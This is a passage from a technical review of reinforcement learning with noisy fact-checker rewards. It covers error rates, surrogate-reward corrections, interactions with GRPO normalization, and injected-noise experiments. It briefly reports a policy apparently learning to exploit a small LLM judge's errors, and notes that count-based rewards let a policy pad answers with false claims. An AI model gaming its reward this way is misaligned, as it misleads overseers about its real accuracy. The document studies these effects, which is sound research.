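That average only emerges over many samples. About 66% of groups of eight answers contain no true answer. These groups cause no update when ρ0 = 0, but when ρ0 = 0.1 the tool accepts at least one falsehood in 57% of them. The resulting updates cancel on average, but in a short run they waste computation and let the policy drift.

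Group normalization adds another difference. Rad and colleagues show that the gap between the average advantages of true and false answers is

J / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. It depends on both error rates and on the policy's accuracy. Applying their formula to four tools with J = 0.7 gives the following, where a signal of 1 means the gap with a perfect tool:

| ρ0 | ρ1 | False share of accepted answers, 5% accuracy | Signal, 5% accuracy | Signal, 95% accuracy |
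|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0% | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 70% | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 77% | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 85% | 0.32 | 0.83 |

False positives slow GRPO more than false negatives do when the policy is usually wrong, and less when it is usually right. So a fact-checker that rarely accepts false claims but often rejects true ones would suit the early training of a weak policy better than the late training of a good one, as long as its errors are random.

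### Training runs with injected noise

**Rad and colleagues** turn the advantage gap into an equation for b, the policy's probability of giving a wrong answer to a prompt:

db/dt = −η · (J / σ) · [b(1 − b)]²

Here t is training time and η is the learning rate. In a model with only two kinds of answer, the average update to the parameter that controls b is b(1 − b) times the advantage gap. Converting that update into a change in b multiplies it by b(1 − b) again, which gives the square. Progress is therefore slow when the policy is nearly always wrong or nearly always right, and a policy that never gives a true answer cannot learn to give one.

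For any positive J, b falls towards zero, so the paper concludes that noise affects the speed of learning but not its final result. The effect on speed can be large. According to the same analysis, the remaining error eventually shrinks as 1/t² without false negatives, but only as 1/t with them. Cutting an already small error rate to a tenth therefore requires total training time to grow about 10-fold with false negatives, instead of about 3-fold.

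The team tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They treated unit test results as the ground truth and flipped them at random. They trained for 1,410 steps with groups of eight responses and no KL penalty, and did five runs per setting. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the 594 held-out problems on the first attempt.

| J | ρ0 | ρ1 | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
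| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The direction of learning changes at J = 0, as predicted. The collapse at J = −0.1 is surprisingly complete for such a small negative value. The team suggests that failing models write longer answers, which hit the length limit and get a reward of 0 even when they would have been right, pushing J down further. It is unclear whether noisy training would eventually catch up, because accuracy was still rising when the runs stopped.

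At J = 0.3, false positives harm learning more than false negatives do. Rad and colleagues connect this to the two late-stage rates, but those rates imply the opposite, because the tool without false negatives has the faster one. The advantage gap is a better explanation. At the starting accuracy of 12.8%, it is about 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. No run got past 21% accuracy, so these runs don't test the predicted reversal for accurate policies.

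**Inverting rewards for whole questions.** In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained with PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO, and inverted the reward for every response to a randomly chosen share of mathematics questions. Gupta and Joshi report that with 40% of questions inverted, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 75.9% without noise. With 50% inverted, the model did not learn.

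J is −1 on an inverted question and +1 on the others, so it averages 0.2 when 40% of the questions are inverted. The model must have learned mainly from what the questions have in common, because the reward favored wrong answers on every inverted question. Such learning may help less in fact-checking, because a method for solving one equation works on the next, but knowing where Marie Curie was born is little help in working out where anyone else was.

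**Flipping groups or single responses.** Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared several patterns of error at the same rate. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, and the reward was the share of unit tests passed. In the main experiment, each time a problem came up, they chose at random, with a fixed probability, whether to invert all test results for the whole group of responses. The table gives the average score from two checks late in training on 90 held-out problems, measured with correct tests.

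| Groups inverted | Average late score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 |
| 10% | 0.884 |
| 20% | 0.884 |
| 30% | 0.870 |
| 40% | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0.355 |

The losses look tiny at error rates up to 20%, but the 95% interval for the difference at 20% ranges from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better. At 50%, results also varied widely between runs.

Errors on single responses lowered scores more than errors on whole groups. When the rewards for 10% of responses were inverted independently, the best scores of Qwen3 8B and another model, GLM4 9B, were 3.6 and 3.9 points lower than without noise. Inverting whole groups at the same rate lowered best scores by less than a point. Most settings with single-response or single-test errors were run only once or twice.

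Part of the reason is that inverting a whole group's rewards reverses the sign of every advantage but preserves their relative sizes, so if 10% of groups are inverted, the other 90% still produce exactly the right update. Independent errors scramble the order within a group. The average observed reward is the same in both cases, so one cannot predict the result from J alone. Errors in real checkers probably lie between the two patterns. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a rule-based checker's failures on eight responses to the same question, although some of that may reflect the question's difficulty.

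Plesner and colleagues also tried 25 combinations of false-positive and false-negative rates, but their design cannot separate the effects of the two kinds of error. Drawing either kind for a group made all the group's test-based rewards equal, which removed the comparison within the group. Of these three experiments, only the one by Rad and colleagues separates the two effects.

A tool's own mistakes can harm learning more than a high rate of random errors. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a 4-billion-parameter language model as judge, the best score was 0.704, compared with an average best of 0.817 when they inverted 40% of groups at random. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 0.871. Each judge was used in only one training run. The smaller judge's rewards kept rising while the true score fell, which is consistent with the policy learning to trigger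 the judge's errors.

Natural errors can also be mild. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines training with weak unit tests that accept some wrong programs but still have a positive J. The share of reward going to wrong programs did not grow in any of three model families, and it shrank in one. Close to half of that reward went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on particular tasks, so a single ρ0 would describe these tests poorly.

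These main results all come from mathematics or code. No published run appears to inject known error rates into a factuality reward. The closest is a small check by Plesner and colleagues on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions for graduates. Qwen3 8B scored 0.540 before training, 0.600 after training without noise and 0.603 after training with 30% of groups inverted, with one run each. GPQA answers are chosen from a fixed list and graded against a key, so the check provides little evidence about open-ended claims.

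### Why the losses vary so much

El Mansouri and colleagues flipped rewards independently. Gupta and Joshi report that this lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. That range is hard to reconcile with the small losses above. El Mansouri's runs used a fixed number of passes through the data, a KL penalty and no clipping, each of which can make noise more harmful.

A fixed budget turns slow learning into a lower final score. The KL penalty adds a loss that more training cannot remove, because a weaker reward signal balances the pull of the reference model sooner. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that accuracy settles at a strictly lower level under noise. Leaving out a small stabilizing constant, the level p in their analysis satisfies

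p / (1 − p) = p_ref / (1 − p_ref) · exp( J / (β · σ) )

where p_ref is the reference model's accuracy. With p_ref = 0.5, β = 1 and the rates 0.1 and 0.2, training settles at about 82% instead of nearly 100%. With β = 0.1, both levels are above 99.99%. The formula assumes that every round of training finds the best policy for its objective, which real training does not do. Still, it suggests that the final level under a light penalty is a minor part of the large losses.

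Clipping limits how far one batch of rewards can move the policy. In the runs by Plesner and colleagues, accepting a response had no further effect on a token once its probability rose above 1.28 times its value under the old policy, and rejecting a response had no further effect once it fell below 0.8 times that value. They show that the average signal shrinks by exactly J only inside this range. Outside it, random reversals add a term that pulls the policy back towards its previous version, so clipping may protect against noisy updates. In a short test, El Mansouri and colleagues found that restoring clipping raised the score under noise by about 6 points.

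The model family also matters, though nobody has established why. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues inverted the rewards for 30% of questions, even though J averaged 0.4. In Plesner and colleagues' code task, the same model reached 0.651 with 10% of groups inverted and 0.658 without noise. Both versions later got worse, and the one trained without noise fell to 0.505. Some of the model's apparent sensitivity to noise may therefore be instability that also occurs without noise.

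Noisy rewards can also make a model worse at tasks it wasn't trained on. Gupta and Joshi report that in Cai and colleagues' experiments, uncorrected noise lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 73.9% to 43.9%. A developer who checks only the trained task would miss a loss like that.

### Gains from random rewards

A reward from a coin toss has ρ0 = ρ1 = 0.5, so J = 0 and the average gradient is zero. Yet Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that such rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, according to Gupta and Joshi, and the gains largely disappeared on a newer mathematics contest, AIME 2025.

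Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, which can strengthen behaviors the model already has even when the reward carries no information. One such behavior in this Qwen model is reasoning in the style of computer code, which helps with mathematics.

A rival explanation is that the model had seen the test. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest of a MATH-500 problem from its first 60% in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark free of such leaks, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that contamination does not explain its own results, because its training data does not appear among the model's listed sources. It holds that random rewards with clipping mainly change how varied the model's outputs are. According to Gupta and Joshi, the paper also finds the clipping bias too small to carry a signal, reports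 gains outside the Qwen family, and points to the model's strength as the explanation.

The prompt also seems to matter. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes random-reward training on meaningless strings of tokens. In OLMo-2, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the string. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a simpler objection, arguing that a claimed gain in reasoning should at least beat what better prompting achieves without any training.

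These explanations can all be partly right, and under any of them, a high score after training on noisy rewards does not prove that the model learned from those rewards. The best safeguard is a control run at J = 0. Lv and colleagues and Rad and colleagues both included one, and their Qwen models gained little or nothing, so random-reward effects probably do not explain their other results. In the runs by Plesner and colleagues, the model's average best score rose from 0.487 to 0.599 even with half the groups inverted. They had left a penalty for missing code blocks intact, so some of the improvement at every noise level may come from better formatting. For a fact-checker, the equivalent control would replace the verdicts with coin tosses and keep any bonuses for detail or style.

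A dataset can also contain less noise than its description suggests. Bridgewater's *Noisy Data Breaks RLVR* (2026) disputes earlier reports that training on "100% incorrect" answers lowers performance by only 5%. According to *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026), Zhu and Kang traced such results to false negatives, in which the checker used to build the noisy data rejected correct answers and they were included in the training set as wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi report that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers in one such set were correct, and that training entirely on wrong answers lowers MATH-500 performance by 9 points.

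## Correcting the reward with a confusion matrix

A developer who knows a tool's error rates can replace each observed reward with a number that equals the true reward on average. The method comes from classification, where it removes bias. It helps less in GRPO because group normalization cancels the correction, and versions that avoid the cancellation mostly change the size of the updates.

### Noisy labels in classification

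Suppose a classifier has to sort claims into true and false, and its training labels come from a tool with ρ0 = 0.1 and ρ1 = 0.2. A claim with a 55% chance of being true gets the label "true" with probability 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.55, or about 0.49. The classifier that best predicts these labels will therefore call the claim false. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, show that constant noise moves the threshold for "true" from 1/2 to

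(1/2 − ρ0) / J

which is 0.57 here. More training data will not move it back.

Their correction, published in 2013, changes the loss, the number that training minimizes. Let L1 be the classifier's loss on a claim if the claim is true, and L0 its loss if the claim is false. Training then uses these values:

- for the label "true", ((1 − ρ0)·L1 − ρ1·L0) / J
- for the label "false", ((1 − ρ1)·L0 − ρ0·L1) / J

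A true claim gets the first value with probability 1 − ρ1 and the second with probability ρ1. Weighting the two values by these probabilities and adding them cancels the L0 terms and leaves L1 with the coefficient ((1 − ρ0)(1 − ρ1) − ρ0·ρ1) / J. The numerator equals J, so the average is L1, the loss with a correct label. The same steps give L0 for a false claim.

The correction increases the error from limited data. Natarajan and colleagues prove a bound in which the term for the classifier's complexity grows by a factor of up to 2/J. They also give a simpler method that weights mistakes by label. With the rates above, a mistake on a claim labelled "true" counts 0.55 and one on a claim labelled "false" counts 0.45, because the "false" labels are less reliable. This method needs only one number, which a developer can tune on held-out data without knowing either error rate.

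A policy does not use such a threshold. It only needs to find the response with the highest average reward, and true responses still have a higher average reward than false ones when the noise is constant and J is positive. So a policy may not need a correction that classification needs.

### The surrogate reward

Wang and colleagues carried the idea over to reinforcement learning in 2020. They call the corrected value a *surrogate reward*. With two reward levels, it solves two equations. Let a be the value given after an acceptance and b the value given after a rejection:

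- for a true claim, (1 − ρ1)·a + ρ1·b = 1
- for a false claim, ρ0·a + (1 − ρ0)·b = 0

The solution is a = (1 − ρ0)/J and b = −ρ0/J.

For more than two levels, let C be the confusion matrix, with a row for each true level and a column for each observed level, and let R be the list of true rewards. The surrogate rewards R̂ must satisfy C·R̂ = R, which says that the average over each row equals the true reward for that row. So

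R̂ = C⁻¹ · R

whenever C has an inverse. For the two-level example, C has the rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8). Its determinant, a number that is zero exactly when no inverse exists, is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.7, which is J. For continuous rewards, the paper divides the range into intervals and treats each interval as a level.

The paper proves three results for a known matrix:

- Q-learning with surrogate rewards converges to the optimal values with probability 1, under the usual conditions on the step sizes (their sum is infinite and the sum of their squares is finite).
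- A version of Q-learning that works in phases needs at most on the order of 1/det(C)² times as many samples as it would with true rewards. With two reward levels this is 1/J², the same factor as for telling two policies apart.
- The variance of the surrogate reward is at least that of the true reward and at most M²·R_max²/det(C)², where M is the number of levels and R_max the largest reward.

The variance bound is loose. With rewards of 0 and 1 and J = 0.7, it allows a variance of up to 8.2. But the observed reward's variance is at most 0.25, so the surrogate's variance is at most 0.25/0.49, or about 0.51. Both maximums grow indefinitely as J approaches zero. To limit the variance, Wang and colleagues suggest mixing the surrogate with an uncorrected reward, which introduces some bias.

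They tested the method on two control tasks and seven Atari games. In CartPole, an agent keeps a pole upright on a moving cart and earns +1 for every step until the pole falls or 200 steps have passed. The noise turned some of these rewards into −1. At the noise level labelled 0.7, a standard deep Q-learning agent scored 17 with the noisy rewards and 186 with surrogate rewards.

In CartPole, noise can change what the agent should do. If more than half of the +1 rewards turn into −1, the average reward per step is negative, and an agent that maximizes total reward should let the pole fall at once. When a fact-checker gives one verdict per answer, the agent can't avoid negative rewards by stopping early, because every answer receives exactly one reward.

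For five of the Atari games, the paper gives scores for PPO at three noise levels:

| Noise level | Total score, noisy rewards | Gain with known rates | Gain with estimated rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,242 | 70% | 85% |
| 0.3 | 5,577 | 120% | 81% |
| 0.7 | 1,494 | 757% | 649% |

The gains compare total scores, so games with high scores dominate them. In Alien, correcting the reward with known error rates lowered the score from 1,835 to 1,737 at the lowest noise level. The huge gains in the last row are probably due to the sign of J. If two reward levels swap 70% of the time, J is −0.4, and an agent trained on the raw reward learns to play badly. Dividing by a negative J restores the correct order of the rewards. A developer who knew that a fact-checker was wrong more often than right could correct its rewards in the same way.

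### Backward and forward correction

Cai and colleagues adapted two corrections to language models. *Backward correction* is the surrogate reward for levels 0 and 1:

r̂ = (r − ρ0) / J

With ρ0 = 0.1 and ρ1 = 0.2, an accepted answer gets 0.9/0.7 = 1.286 and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7 = −0.143. The averages come out as they should:

- true answer: 0.8 × 1.286 + 0.2 × (−0.143) = 1.029 − 0.029 = 1
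- false answer: 0.1 × 1.286 + 0.9 × (−0.143) = 0.129 − 0.129 = 0

In general, the observed reward averages ρ0 + J·r*, so subtracting ρ0 and dividing by J gives a reward that averages r*. If the tool's errors also don't depend on how the policy worded the answer, given whether the answer is true, then replacing r with r̂ gives, on average, the same policy gradient as a perfect tool.

*Forward correction* leaves the reward alone and multiplies the score function by a weight that depends on the verdict:

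- w = ρ1 for an accepted answer
- w = ρ1 − 1 for a rejected answer

With the same rates, the weights are 0.2 and −0.8. They average 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−0.8) = 0 for a true answer and 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × (−0.8) = −0.7, or −J, for a false one. So on average, only false answers change the policy, and the change makes those answers less likely.

This update points in the right direction on average because the score function averages to zero, so making false answers less likely has the same average effect as making true ones more likely. Under the same independence assumption, the average update is −J times false answers' contribution to the average score function. The contributions from true and false answers sum to zero, so the average update equals J times the contribution from true answers, or J times the gradient for a perfect tool.

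Cai and colleagues recommend the forward form partly because it needs only ρ1 and partly because it avoids dividing by J, which inflates the variance when J is small. But the two forms are closer than they look. A little algebra gives

w = J · (r̂ − 1)

The forward weight is the backward value minus a baseline of 1, multiplied by J. In the example, 0.7 × (1.286 − 1) = 0.2 and 0.7 × (−0.143 − 1) = −0.8. Multiplying by J shrinks the signal and the noise by the same factor, so it brings no statistical advantage by itself. Any difference in variance relative to the signal comes from the baseline.

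The forward weight can also be written as r − (1 − ρ1), the observed reward minus a constant. Subtracting a constant does not change the average gradient, so the forward correction has the same expected update as plain training on r, even if the value of ρ1 is wrong.

### Why group normalization cancels the correction

With two reward levels, every corrected reward has the form a·r + b, where a and b are constants. Group normalization removes b when it subtracts the group's mean, and it removes a, apart from its sign, when it divides by the standard deviation. If a is positive, the advantage is therefore the same as it would be without the correction, as Cai et al. and El Mansouri et al. both point out. Correcting the rewards before passing them to standard GRPO then changes nothing, except for a tiny effect of the constant that prevents division by zero.

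Each team avoids the cancellation by changing what comes after the correction.

For Dr. GRPO, El Mansouri and colleagues apply backward correction and then subtract the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so the advantage becomes (r − mean(r))/J. In their theory, the rates are specific to each prompt, so each prompt has its own J.

**GRPO with a corrected standard deviation.** The same team also offers a version that keeps the division but estimates the standard deviation that the true rewards would have had. The variance of the corrected rewards has two parts, one from the policy's mix of true and false answers and one from the tool's errors. Subtracting the second part leaves an unbiased estimate of the true variance:

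Z = Var(r̂) − [ r̄·ρ1(1 − ρ1) + (1 − r̄)·ρ0(1 − ρ0) ] / J²

Here r̄ is the group's mean corrected reward, which estimates the policy's accuracy. The advantage is (r̂ − r̄)/√Z.

Cai and colleagues take each response's backward value, subtract the average for the other responses in the group, and divide only by a fixed or slowly changing number before using the result in GRPO. They use the forward weights as they are, without subtracting a group baseline.

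The table shows the effect in a group of four answers. It gives the number that multiplies the score function when the tool accepts one answer and when it rejects all four. The rates are again 0.1 and 0.2, and the fixed scale is 1.

| Method | Accepted answer | Each rejected answer | Each answer if all four are rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, uncorrected | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0 |
| GRPO, corrected before normalization | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0 |
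| GRPO with corrected standard deviation | +1.97 | −0.66 | 0 |
| Dr. GRPO, uncorrected | +0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Dr. GRPO, corrected | +1.07 | −0.36 | 0 |
| Backward correction, fixed scale | +1.43 | −0.48 | 0 |
| Forward correction | +0.20 | −0.80 | −0.80 |

In every row but the last, the accepted answer counts three times as much as each rejected one, so correcting the reward changes only the size of the group's update.

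### What remains of the correction

For Dr. GRPO with one pair of error rates for all prompts, the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J, or 1.43 in the example. A developer could get the same objective without knowing the error rates by multiplying the KL weight β by 0.7 and the learning rate by 1.43. The correction does more when the rates differ between prompts, because it then restores the full weight of prompts that the tool judges less accurately. However, El Mansouri and colleagues estimated one pair for all prompts in their experiments and left rates for each type of prompt to future work.

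The corrected standard deviation changes how much weight prompts get relative to each other. Compared with uncorrected GRPO, it enlarges the average update by a factor of 1.4 when the policy answers half of a prompt's samples correctly, 2.2 at 5% accuracy and 2.8 at 95%. This restores the updates of noise-free GRPO, including the extra weight it tends to give very easy and very hard prompts, a tendency that Dr. GRPO was designed to remove.

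The variance estimate Z can also be poor in small groups. In a group of eight with one rejection, it is −0.09, although a variance cannot be negative. The algorithm then substitutes a small positive floor, and a smaller floor makes the group's update larger. Even a policy that is always right would have exactly one rejection in about a third of its groups, and in those groups training would strongly penalize a true answer.

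For backward correction with a fixed scale, the multiplier matters even less. Cai and colleagues train with AdamW, an optimizer that divides each parameter's step by a running measure of its gradient's size, so a constant multiplier on the whole gradient nearly cancels. The multiplier still changes the weight of the reward relative to the KL penalty, but they set the penalty's coefficient, β, to only 0.001.

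Forward correction differs from plain training in more ways, because its offset cancels out only on average, and only with the unmodified policy gradient. When the tool rejects every answer in a group, standard GRPO makes no update, but forward correction pushes every answer down with a weight of 0.8. These pushes cancel over many samples but add randomness to a single batch. This randomness is greatest early in training, when a weak policy gets mostly rejections, and smallest when the policy is accurate and its average observed reward is close to the baseline of 0.8.

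The cancellation also fails when the training code divides each answer's contribution by its length, as GRPO commonly does. A constant weight then changes the average update by the weight times the gradient of the average of 1/length, so a weight of −0.8 favours longer answers. Clipping also creates asymmetry, because it limits increases and decreases in probability at different points. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of ρ1 matters because of such details, not because of the basic theory.

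### Results with injected noise

El Mansouri and colleagues flipped correct rewards at known rates and trained small models with Dr. GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on the harder MATH benchmark. Correction raised the final accuracy in all 16 settings they report. A selection, in per cent:

| Model and task | ρ0, ρ1 | No noise | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
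| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 0.1, 0.2 | 74.3 | 69.4 | 71.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 0.4, 0.5 | 74.3 | 48.4 | 56.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 0.1, 0.2 | 65.7 | 59.8 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 0.1, 0.2 | 52.2 | 39.5 | 45.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 0.3, 0.4 | 52.8 | 52.6 | 53.0 |

Gains in all sixteen comparisons are unlikely to be luck. But the uncorrected runs had a fixed training budget and a KL penalty, the conditions under which a stronger reward signal helps most. A fairer baseline would be an uncorrected run with a tuned learning rate and KL weight. Until someone runs that comparison, the gains are evidence that noisy runs need larger updates, and weaker evidence that training requires knowing the fact-checker's error rates, ρ0 and ρ1.

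The corrected Llama-3.2-1B also beat its noise-free run by 5 points. The theory does not predict this, since correction can at best restore the noise-free gradient. The paper suggests that the noise and its correction act as a regularizer. Wang and colleagues saw the same effect in CartPole and suspected that extra exploration caused it, but neither explanation has been tested.

The team ran three versions of GRPO on Qwen3-0.6B: standard GRPO, GRPO with the corrected reward and ordinary group normalization, and GRPO with the corrected standard deviation. The first two are the same algorithm by the cancellation argument, so comparing their results gives an unplanned check on how much results vary by chance.

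| Source of reward | Standard GRPO | Corrected, ordinary normalization | Corrected standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rewards with injected noise | 75.7 | 75.4 | 77.9 |
| Reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B | 76.5 | 72.8 | 79.1 |
| AceMath-7B reward model | 72.4 | 73.1 | 75.2 |

The paper takes the drop from 76.5 to 72.8 as evidence that correcting the reward alone does harm. But two runs of the same algorithm should differ only by chance or small numerical details. If those can produce a gap of 3.7 points, they could also produce the 2.7-point gain from the full correction in the same row, although the full correction did better in all three rows.

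Cai and colleagues added noise at rates of 0.1 and 0.2, trained four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, and averaged the results over five random seeds. Both corrections beat uncorrected training and came close to training with clean rewards. They also prevented the damage to other abilities. Llama-3.2-3B lost 30 points on ARC-Challenge when trained on noisy rewards without correction, but stayed at about 74% with either correction.

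This recovery is large for a correction that mathematically amounts to a different multiplier or baseline. The corrected runs also stopped dividing by the group's standard deviation, which may explain part of the improvement. None of the reported comparisons separates the two changes. Separating them would require a run with uncorrected rewards but the same baseline and fixed scale as the corrected runs.

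### Results with real verifiers

Real tools are a harder test of the method because no experimenter chose their error rates. El Mansouri and colleagues used two existing reward models as checkers for GSM8K, turning their scores into yes-or-no verdicts. On problems with known answers, the Llama-based model had error rates of ρ0 = 0.22 and ρ1 = 0.32, and AceMath had ρ0 = 0.02 and ρ1 = 0.39. With Dr. GRPO, correction added 2.3 points for Qwen3-0.6B with either checker, and 4.5 and 6.7 points for Llama-3.2-1B. On programming problems, with a reward model that accepted 53% of wrong programs, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

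Cai and colleagues started with a rule-based checker of mathematical answers, which almost never accepts a wrong one. They also had a small language model review some of the rejections, which they call appeals. These appeals can restore rewards to wrongly rejected answers, and they supply the estimate of ρ1 for forward correction. The table gives average accuracy over six benchmarks, in per cent.

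| Model | Rule-based checker | Language model as checker | Rules with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

With one attempt per problem, forward correction scored 1.4 to 2.4 points higher than the plain rule-based checker. With eight attempts, it scored higher for two models and slightly lower for the other two.

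In the appeals column, overturning false negatives lowered the average for three of the four models. This is puzzling, because it should have helped if false negatives were what held training back. The reviewing model may have accepted too many wrong answers. Still, the result fits the suspicion that forward correction helps because it handles advantages differently, not because it repairs the tool's errors.

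### Misstated error rates

Suppose the developer uses estimates ρ̂0 and ρ̂1, and let Ĵ = 1 − ρ̂0 − ρ̂1. The backward value then averages

(ρ0 − ρ̂0)/Ĵ + (J/Ĵ)·r*

The first term is a constant, which a baseline removes. The remaining term is the true reward times J/Ĵ, so if J and Ĵ are both positive, wrong estimates change the size of the average update but not its direction. El Mansouri and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their bound on policy improvement, where estimation errors appear only as a scaling factor.

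Cai and colleagues tested this by injecting noise at rates of 0.1 and 0.2 and giving the algorithm incorrect estimates of these rates. Backward correction worked well when the estimates were too low, but its accuracy fell as they rose above the true rates. If the developer estimates ρ1 as 0.3 instead of 0.2, the multiplier 1/Ĵ rises from 1.43 to 1.67, making each update larger and noisier. An estimate of 0.1 lowers the multiplier to 1.25, which only slows learning. The asymmetry grows as J shrinks. With a true J of 0.2, overestimating one rate by 0.1 doubles the multiplier, while underestimating that rate by 0.1 cuts the multiplier by a third.

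Wrong values of ρ1 barely affected forward correction. This is expected from the algebra, since an estimate of 0.3 changes the weights from 0.2 and −0.8 to 0.3 and −0.7, and the difference between them is still 1. A developer who has only rough estimates should therefore prefer forward correction, or choose low estimates when using backward correction.

### Answers with several claims

The correction matters more when answers contain different numbers of claims. If the reward is the number of accepted claims, an answer with t true claims and f false ones receives (1 − ρ1)·t + ρ0·f on average. Each extra false claim adds ρ0 to the average reward, so the policy gains by padding its answers with false claims. Applying backward correction to each verdict before adding them up makes the average reward exactly t, which removes this gain. Group normalization cannot cancel this change, because the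 amount subtracted depends on the number of claims in the answer. Cai and colleagues describe a version of their method for rewards on separate steps of an answer, which would also suit separate claims.

For the fraction of accepted claims, the correction is again a constant shift and a constant factor, and group normalization cancels it as before.

Under the all-claims rule, one can multiply the corrected values of the separate claims. If the errors are independent, the product averages 1 when every claim is true and 0 otherwise, which removes the rule's bias against long answers. But the product can vary so much that it is almost useless as a reward in practice. With the rates estimated earlier for VeriScore, 3% and 32%, each accepted claim has a corrected value of 1.49. A true answer with ten claims would receive about 55 if the tool accepted all ten, which happens about one time in 47,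 and a small or negative amount otherwise.

### Three verdicts

Many fact-checkers return "supported", "refuted" or "not enough evidence". The confusion matrix then has two rows, for true and false claims, and three columns, for the verdicts, so it has no ordinary inverse. *A Theory of Learning with Corrupted Labels* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2018) extends the method of Natarajan and colleagues to such cases and shows that it works whenever some linear operation recovers the clean probabilities from the corrupted ones. One of the paper's examples is a dataset with some missing labels, which resembles a tool that never errs but sometimes reaches no verdict. Like the other methods here, the extended method assumes that error rates are fixed and known.

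Take a tool with these probabilities:

| | Supported | Not enough evidence | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claim | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| False claim | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Unbiased values must average 1 over the first row and 0 over the second. That makes two equations for three unknowns, so there are infinitely many solutions. Setting the middle value to 0 gives 1.48, 0 and −0.37:

- true claim: 0.7 × 1.48 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × (−0.37) = 1.00
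- false claim: 0.1 × 1.48 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.4 × (−0.37) = 0.00

Adding any multiple of (1, −9, 11) to these values gives another solution, because those three numbers average to zero over both rows.

Since all the solutions are right on average, the sensible choice is the one with the least variance. It depends on how often the policy's claims are true. If half of them are, the solutions compare as follows:

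| Treatment of "not enough evidence" | Values | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Value of zero | 1.48, 0, −0.37 | 0.662 |
| Least variance | 1.49, −0.06, −0.29 | 0.659 |
| Same as refuted | 1.50, −0.17, −0.17 | 0.667 |
| Same as supported | 1.33, 1.33, −2.00 | 2.083 |

For this tool, "not enough evidence" and "refuted" are about equally strong signs that a claim is false. Treating "not enough evidence" as a separate verdict here therefore adds almost nothing over counting it as a rejection, but counting it as an acceptance triples the variance.

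Keeping open cases as a separate third verdict helps more when that verdict reveals little about whether a claim is true. Suppose that the tool accepts true claims with probability 0.55, leaves them open with probability 0.40 and rejects them with probability 0.05, and that the corresponding probabilities for false claims are 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50. The corrected rewards with the lowest variance are then 1.52, 0.50 and −0.70, with a variance of 0.74. The variance is 1.08 if open cases count as rejections and 0.98 if they count as acceptances. In general, the lowest-variance rewards are a linear function of the probability that a claim is true given the verdict. If that probability is one half, as it is for open cases here, the reward is halfway between those for truth and falsehood.

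When a correction uses three reward values, group normalization removes their shift and scale but preserves the position of the middle verdict's value between the other two. For a single claim with constant error rates, that position is the only thing a GRPO user can learn from the confusion matrix. Getting it wrong means that training requires more samples, but it does not change the direction of learning, provided that true claims still earn more on average than false ones.

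## Estimating the tool's error rates

To correct a reward with a confusion matrix, a developer needs values for ρ0 and ρ1. The most direct method is to have people check a sample of claims. Cheaper methods replace the people with repeated queries, a second model or a panel of models, but rely on stronger assumptions about the tool's errors.

### Checking a sample by hand

Suppose the policy makes 1,000 claims and the tool accepts 700 of them. An auditor checks 100 of the accepted claims and finds 10 false, then checks 100 of the rejected claims and finds 40 true. These shares are not the error rates, because ρ0 is a share of false claims and ρ1 a share of true ones. Scaling each sample up to its group gives the counts that matter:

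| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 630 | 120 | 750 |
| False | 70 | 180 | 250 |

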